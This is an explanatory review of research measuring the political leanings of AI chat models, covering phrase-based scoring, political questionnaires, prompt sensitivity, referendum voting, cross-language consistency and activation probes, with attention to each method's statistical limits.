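*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) applied four methods to 20 chat models. Its publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative think tank, but the prompts, answers and labels are public, so people who distrust the publisher can check the work.

| Method | Material | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | Policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures | Similarity to each party's two-word phrases in Congress | All 20 models closer to Democrats |
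| Viewpoints | The same policy recommendations | GPT-4o mini labels each one left, centre or right | All 20 models mostly left |
| Sentiment | The same comments on public figures | GPT-4o mini labels each one negative, neutral or positive | Warmer towards figures on the left |
| Questionnaires | Three political tests, ten times each | GPT-3.5 matches answers to options, then the tests' own rules apply | Left of centre on average, on economic and social questions |

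The four methods provide fewer than four independent checks, because the first three score the same texts and a fault in the prompts would affect them all. One prompt asks how the United States could "refine its policies" on a topic, which may invite proposals for new government programmes. The second and third methods also share a judge, but its errors are probably too small to explain such one-sided results. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, placed news articles only 0.07 points too far left on a scale from −3 to +3, although news articles are a different kind of text from those scored here.

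Rozado validated the phrase method by scoring a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. This shows that the method ranks texts in roughly the right order, but not that a score of zero is neutral. A model trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, while one trained to be left-wing used far more Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than phrases such as "balanced budget". If so, a politically neutral model would also use more Democratic phrases than Republican ones.

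To combine the methods, Rozado converted each model's result on each method to a z-score,

z = (x − average of the models) / standard deviation of the models,

and averaged the four. This puts different scales on an equal footing, but it discards the neutral point. Three models that scored −3, −4 and −5 would get z-scores of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, although all three are on the left. The evidence for a left lean therefore comes from the separate results, and the combined index only ranks the models.

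Google's Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased model, Grok as the second least, and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most biased. Four of the five least biased models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Rozado warns that the incoherent text of base models may make them look milder than they are, and the same could be true of small chat models. He notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

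### Three questionnaires and 26 models

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* compared three online questionnaires, the Political Compass Test, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items), by giving each of 26 models every test ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models (96.2%, though the paper's abstract gives 96.3%) landed in the libertarian-left quarter. The exception, Command R, fell just inside the authoritarian-left quarter.

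The published averages show how many of the 26 models fell on each side of the midpoint in all three tests:

| Direction | Political Compass | SapplyValues | 8Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on economics | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Libertarian, or against authority | 25 | 5 | 23 |
| Culturally progressive | no such axis | 26 | 26 |

The tests agree closely on economics, where the correlations between their scores are 0.91 to 0.92 and Grok 4 is the only exception. They disagree on authority. GPT-4.1, for example, scored −5.4 (firmly libertarian) on the Political Compass's social axis but +2.1 (on the authoritarian side) on SapplyValues' authority axis. The correlation between those two axes was only 0.03. The Political Compass's social axis correlated much more strongly with cultural progressivism (0.64 or 0.72 in absolute value, depending on the analysis). The test therefore seems to reflect the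 models' views on culture more than their views on state power, so "libertarian left" may be a misleading label for them.

For seven models, the researchers also compared every axis with every other, a procedure called multitrait-multimethod analysis. The average correlation was 0.82 for the same trait in different tests, 0.34 for different traits in the same test, and 0.18 for different traits in different tests. The first figure is the highest, as it should be. The gap between the other two is a rough estimate of how much two scores resemble each other just because they come from the same questionnaire. But all three tests used the same prompt template, which required a single answer code, so the analysis can't show how much of the 0.82 comes from the shared template.

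### A stable order and a stable position

The same seven models also answered each test with ten different opening lines, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". The researchers then calculated

η² = variance between the models' averages / total variance.

Model identity explained at least 90% of the variance on eight of the nine axes and 73% on the ninth, SapplyValues' authority axis. The opening line explained at most about 2%. This result seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, who shifted two models' scores by about 3 points with the same ten opening lines.

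One reason is that η² depends on which models and prompts the researcher includes. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the seven models' average scores ranged from −6.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to +3.0 (Grok 4.1 Fast). The variance between these averages was about 8.4, while the variance within each model was about 0.06. If each model's score had instead varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, model identity would have explained 8.4 / (8.4 + 4), or 68%, of the variance. If Grok, the only model on the right, had also been left out, model identity would have explained 27%.

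All ten versions also introduced the test as an academic survey and required one answer code in a fixed data format. Because these features were the same in every version, their effect on the answers could not appear as variance between versions. Debevc and colleagues, who varied the language, instructions and answer format, found much larger effects. The audit also used newer models than Röttger and colleagues did, and these may answer more consistently.

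Even large prompt effects can leave the order of the models unchanged. Suppose model A scores −6 with one prompt and −3 with another, and model B scores −4 and −1. A is 2 points to the left of B with both prompts, so the comparison is reliable. But changing the prompt moves each model 3 points, and differences between the models explain only 31% of the variance in the four scores. Either prompt would therefore show which model is further left, but the two would give very different estimates of how far left each model is.

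A bigger change of task can also change how models rank from left to right. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress and answer 46 survey questions as voters. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. The models' general leaning was more consistent, since every model scored on the Democratic side as a voter and most were to the left of the typical Republican as legislators.

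Rewording the instruction to answer as a voter mattered much less. The answers before and after had an average Cohen's κ of about 0.7. This statistic is 0 when answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers stayed the same and the answers to about 14 of the 92 questions in this check changed.

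### From policy questions to real referenda

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether two measures of the same models' political leaning agreed (convergent validity) and found that they did not. The first was Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application with 75 policy questions. The second was a set of 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026, for which the models read the government's official summary and voted yes or no.

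On Smartvote, eight leading models generally agreed more with parties further to the left. On the referenda, most of them agreed more with centrist parties than with any others. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than their agreement with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referenda. A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda (rank correlation −0.25).

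The last result is weak, because with eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6. Two of the eight, Grok and Mistral, also answered no to almost every question. The change in the parties' order is harder to dismiss, but it has more than one possible cause. The models may give more cautious answers about concrete laws than about general proposals. They may also have repeated the actual referendum results from their training data, since the prompts gave each referendum's title and date, and GPT-5.4 matched the real result in 47 of the 48. A model that repeated known results would agree with the parties that are usually on the winning side.

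Having models vote on real motions does not always produce a centrist result. Chen and colleagues found that models' votes on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions matched those of left-wing parties most often, which agrees with studies based on voting advice applications. They left open whether the two kinds of test will keep agreeing as models change.

### Predicting behaviour in other tasks

A questionnaire score would be more useful if it predicted a model's errors on the tasks people give it. The 26-model audit tested this by having each model rate 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right) and comparing the ratings with labels from Ground News. This news aggregator labels whole outlets, so a plain weather report from a right-wing outlet counts as right-wing.

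On average, the models rated articles 0.26 points further left than the labels did, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. Part of this gap may come from models cautiously rating articles near the centre. The labels averaged slightly right of centre, so a model that rated every article 0, the centre of the scale, would have been about 0.09 points too far left on average.

The models correctly identified far-left articles 19% of the time and far-right ones 2% of the time. But the far-left figure comes from only 78 ratings, or three articles each rated by 26 models, compared with 28 articles on the far right, so it is poor evidence that models recognise one extreme better than the other.

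None of the questionnaire scores significantly predicted a model's rating errors. Cultural progressivism came closest (p = 0.066), with more progressive models showing a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles. That result depends on the three far-left articles. A sample of 26 models would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more.

In an earlier paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured the political leanings of pretrained language models and then trained hate speech and misinformation detectors on top of them. The models' leanings affected what the detectors flagged. This finding is compatible with the audit's, because the audit prompted finished models, most of them chat assistants, and did not train new detectors. When Debevc and colleagues assigned political roles by prompt,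 the effects on labelling were modest and varied with the task.

A less demanding check is whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts its answer to the same question asked another way. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international, such as the status of Crimea and China's treatment of minorities. They asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then changed the procedure in four ways:

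| Change | Stances that differed from the direct answer |
|---|---|
| Adding an argument against the model's stance | 45 of 216 (21%) |
| Adding arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Reversing the question, such as "unjustified" for "justified" | 27 of 216 (13%) |
| Asking in a local language | 30 of 126 (24%) |

A single change usually didn't alter a model's stance, but the stance stayed the same under every change tried in only 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%). Every model also gave the opposite answer to at least one direct question when the researchers paraphrased it. For disputes between countries with different languages, the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's claim in Turkish.

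Some stances were much more stable. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, and on four of them its stance stayed the same whichever procedure was used. This is good evidence of a lasting tendency on those subjects, because most of the other models took the opposite side on the same questions. However, it does not place DeepSeek on the left or the right. A small Llama model classified all the answers, and Grok 3 mini judged its classifications. People checked a sample of 60 of Grok's judgements and found 58 correct.

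### Looking inside the model

Another approach examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its answers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three small open models this way. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of the 552 politicians in their dataset, which covered the members of the 2019–2021 US Congress and the president. As the model processed each prompt, they recorded the activations of its attention heads (Llama 2 7B has 1,024), the components that combine information from different parts of a text.

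Each politician already had a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). For each attention head, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations x₁ to x_d that predicts this score:

ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

They chose the weights that minimised

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λΣθⱼ²,

where yᵢ is politician i's real score and the second term discourages large weights, which would fit quirks of the sample. The weights define a direction among the activations, with liberal at one end and conservative at the other.

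The best probes ranked politicians they had not been fitted to with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. The same probes, fitted only to politicians, also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Pushing the activations along this direction made the models' essays more liberal or conservative.

None of this shows which way a model leans, because a model must distinguish liberal from conservative text internally to write a speech for either side, whether or not it leans itself. When one of the models wrote a balanced essay on immigration, the probe gave liberal readings during the case for immigration and conservative readings during the case against. Averaging the readings over the essay would measure the slant of that text, much as counting phrases does.

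The probe also depends on outside judgements. Its scale comes from how American politicians voted, and the check on news outlets used ratings by panels of people. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) instead derived directions from contrasting statements, but someone first has to label those statements left or right. Activations also depend on the prompt. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that adopting a liberal or conservative persona reorganises how a model represents common words.

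Internal and external measures can also disagree. Kim and colleagues report that the probe readings for Mistral 7B's writing on policy issues might indicate a conservative skew. Yet GPT-4o rated essays that Mistral wrote without steering as leaning liberal. The two sets of texts came from different prompts, which may explain the difference, but the activations don't show which result better measures Mistral's political leaning.

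Removing a model's partisan direction does not produce a neutral baseline either. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party. Given a random tweet from each party, a probe using that direction would rank the two correctly 94.5% of the time. With the direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders in bland biographical terms. But it still continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care" and predicted that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis.
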